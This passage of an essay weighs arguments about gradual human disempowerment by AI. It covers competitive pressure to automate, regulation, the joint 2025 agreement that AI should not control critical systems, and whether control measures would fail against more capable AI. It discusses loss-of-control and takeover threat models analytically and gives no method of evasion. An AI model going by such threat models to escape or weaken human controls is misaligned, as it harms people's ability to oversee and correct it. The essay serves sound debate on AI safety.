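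The figures weaken the claim that institutions will test a system before it influences important decisions. If three quarters of doctors have already consulted a chatbot about patients, a hospital committee that later studies whether to allow this is considering a practice already in use. In the data on coding agents, experienced users let the agents work with fewer approvals, so control also passed to AI through habit, without a formal decision.

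The AI Futures Project also objects to the omission of military AI. Its members consider the military central to any arms race, and since civilian companies make the leading American models, a government that wants those models for war may hesitate to regulate the companies. The objection seems right, because excluding the military leaves out the setting where competition is fiercest and mistakes are hardest to reverse.

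### When each transfer of control is reasonable

The combined effect of many people adopting AI could be dangerous even if none of them is reckless. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power. Seth Baum's gradual scenario ends in a similar loss of control, but Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail why people might not be able to stop it.

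They begin by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control, but much of their influence comes from being hard to replace. If AI becomes better and cheaper than humans at most work, that influence shrinks, even if elections continue. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are content.

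Competition pushes in this direction. Suppose a country has 20 electricity companies, and each could save £3 million a year by letting AI run its control room and dismissing the staff who know how to do it by hand. Each company that does so adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a long national blackout, which would cost the companies £20 billion between them. That is an expected cost of £20 million a year, or £1 million for each of the 20. These invented figures give the following results:

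| Situation | Yearly effect on one company |
|---|---|
| It alone switches to AI | Saves £3 million, bears £1 million in added risk |
| All 20 switch | Saves £3 million, bears £20 million in added risk |
| It alone switches back after all 20 have switched | Loses £3 million, avoids £1 million in risk |

Each manager makes a sensible decision, but every company ends up £17 million a year worse off. No company gains by reversing its decision on its own. Reversing it also gets harder over time, because the dismissed operators retire and nobody trains new ones.

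The effects can spread from one part of society to another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, which make further automation easier. People might notice this and still fail to stop it, because anyone who held back would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as a way to gain time.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the electricity example. They point out that races to cut safety are old, and that regulators ended many of them, including those among American factories, meatpackers and steamboats, by making companies pay for the harm they caused. In that example, no company would switch if each had to pay the full £20 million for the risk it added. Narayanan and Kapoor take slow, cumulative harms from AI seriously, including inequality and the erosion of democracy, but think such harms are unlikely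 to be existential.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the gradual scenarios leave out politics. He objects that they include only feedback that makes things worse. People would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and those conflicts could slow or reverse the process. He cites the historian Alex Roland's remark that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also thinks the largest upheaval may come before advanced AI arrives, from people's reactions to expecting it.

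He is right that a forecast of decline is incomplete if it leaves out serious opposition. Workers have resisted machines for two centuries, and the humanities scholars who lost their grants went to court and won. But people's resistance has often depended on being needed. A strike works because the employer loses money when the workers stay at home. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will reduce the value of human work, strikes would be effective in the early years but weak later, when people might have more reason to strike. Court rulings and votes don't lose their force in the same way, but they still depend on someone obeying them.

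Regulators face a similar problem. A national regulator can make electricity companies pay for the risks they create, but a government has a harder time restraining an industry it considers essential to its rivalry with another country. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, which gives it a reason to be careful. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power stations.

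Gradual disempowerment depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people across most of the economy, and the models of 2026 are far from that. For now, the case for expecting it is an argument about incentives, and the evidence consists of small transfers of control that people could still reverse.

### The joint article of November 2025

The AI Futures Project was best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. At a workshop in July 2025, one of its authors, Thomas Larsen, joined Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised by the lack of them. Carlini then brought together Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors, and wrote a first draft. The six published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk that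 November.

They agreed that present AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and named data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making as extreme cases. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved. People should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

Five people who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming, and about what it would mean, all advise against handing AI control of anything critical. For the argument for caution, this is the most useful agreement in the debate. People can follow the advice without deciding whether language models understand what they write.

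However, the word "autonomous" leaves some cases out. A ban on autonomous control would not have applied to the cancellation of the humanities grants, because officials made every decision. Nor would it apply to a commander who approves targets as fast as the software proposes them. The headline on this point, that AIs "must not make important decisions", is broader, but it does not specify when a person who follows a recommendation has made the decision.

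They still disagree about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They all accept that AI would stop being a normal technology if it reached this level within the decade.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| How would strong AGI come about? | Through slow feedback from use in the real world | Through AI that automates AI research |
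| When? | Not any time soon | Middle estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| What would keep it safe? | Many kinds of control, with alignment as a help | Alignment above all, because other controls would fail |
| Should AI ever run critical systems? | No later exception stated | Perhaps, after rigorous proof that it is safe |

The *AI 2027* team explains the third difference by comparing ordinary security with espionage. A good password stops a common criminal but not a determined intelligence service, and a spy agency has to worry about whether its own employees are loyal. The team thinks controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, mainly because they gain time, and concedes that they might work indefinitely if AI never gets much beyond that level.

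Some of the two groups' joint forecasts are already out of date. They thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that it could not work alone for long periods before strong AGI. Within a year, agents had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and could work largely alone for days. If mathematics counts as science, both groups underestimated AI's capabilities. Their advice about control doesn't depend on these forecasts, and better agents make it more urgent.

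### The position in November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view when they started a nonprofit research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will.

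Kapoor and colleagues now place themselves between two groups. One group, in which they include both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change, and they want a range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences.

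The largest shift is that they now give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they discussed it briefly and thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to leap suddenly. Recursive self-improvement is now the first item on their research agenda. They had acknowledged, in a passage the joint article quotes, that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this would become more likely if AI achieved it.

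Kapoor and colleagues' own tests so far support their view. They asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and tasks that call for judgment. METR found faster progress at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to AI. That is evidence against this view, although a company can speed up its research a great deal by automating only the parts that are easy to check.

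Their plan to reform institutions is slightly at odds with the reassurance in the 2025 essay. Slow procedures were part of the reason they expected people to keep control. Now, using medicine as an example, they ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, partly through computer simulations. Patients would benefit if that removed needless delay. But clinical trials are slow partly because they catch drugs that harm people, and a regulator who let a model's prediction replace the trial would be handing the model control over that safety check.
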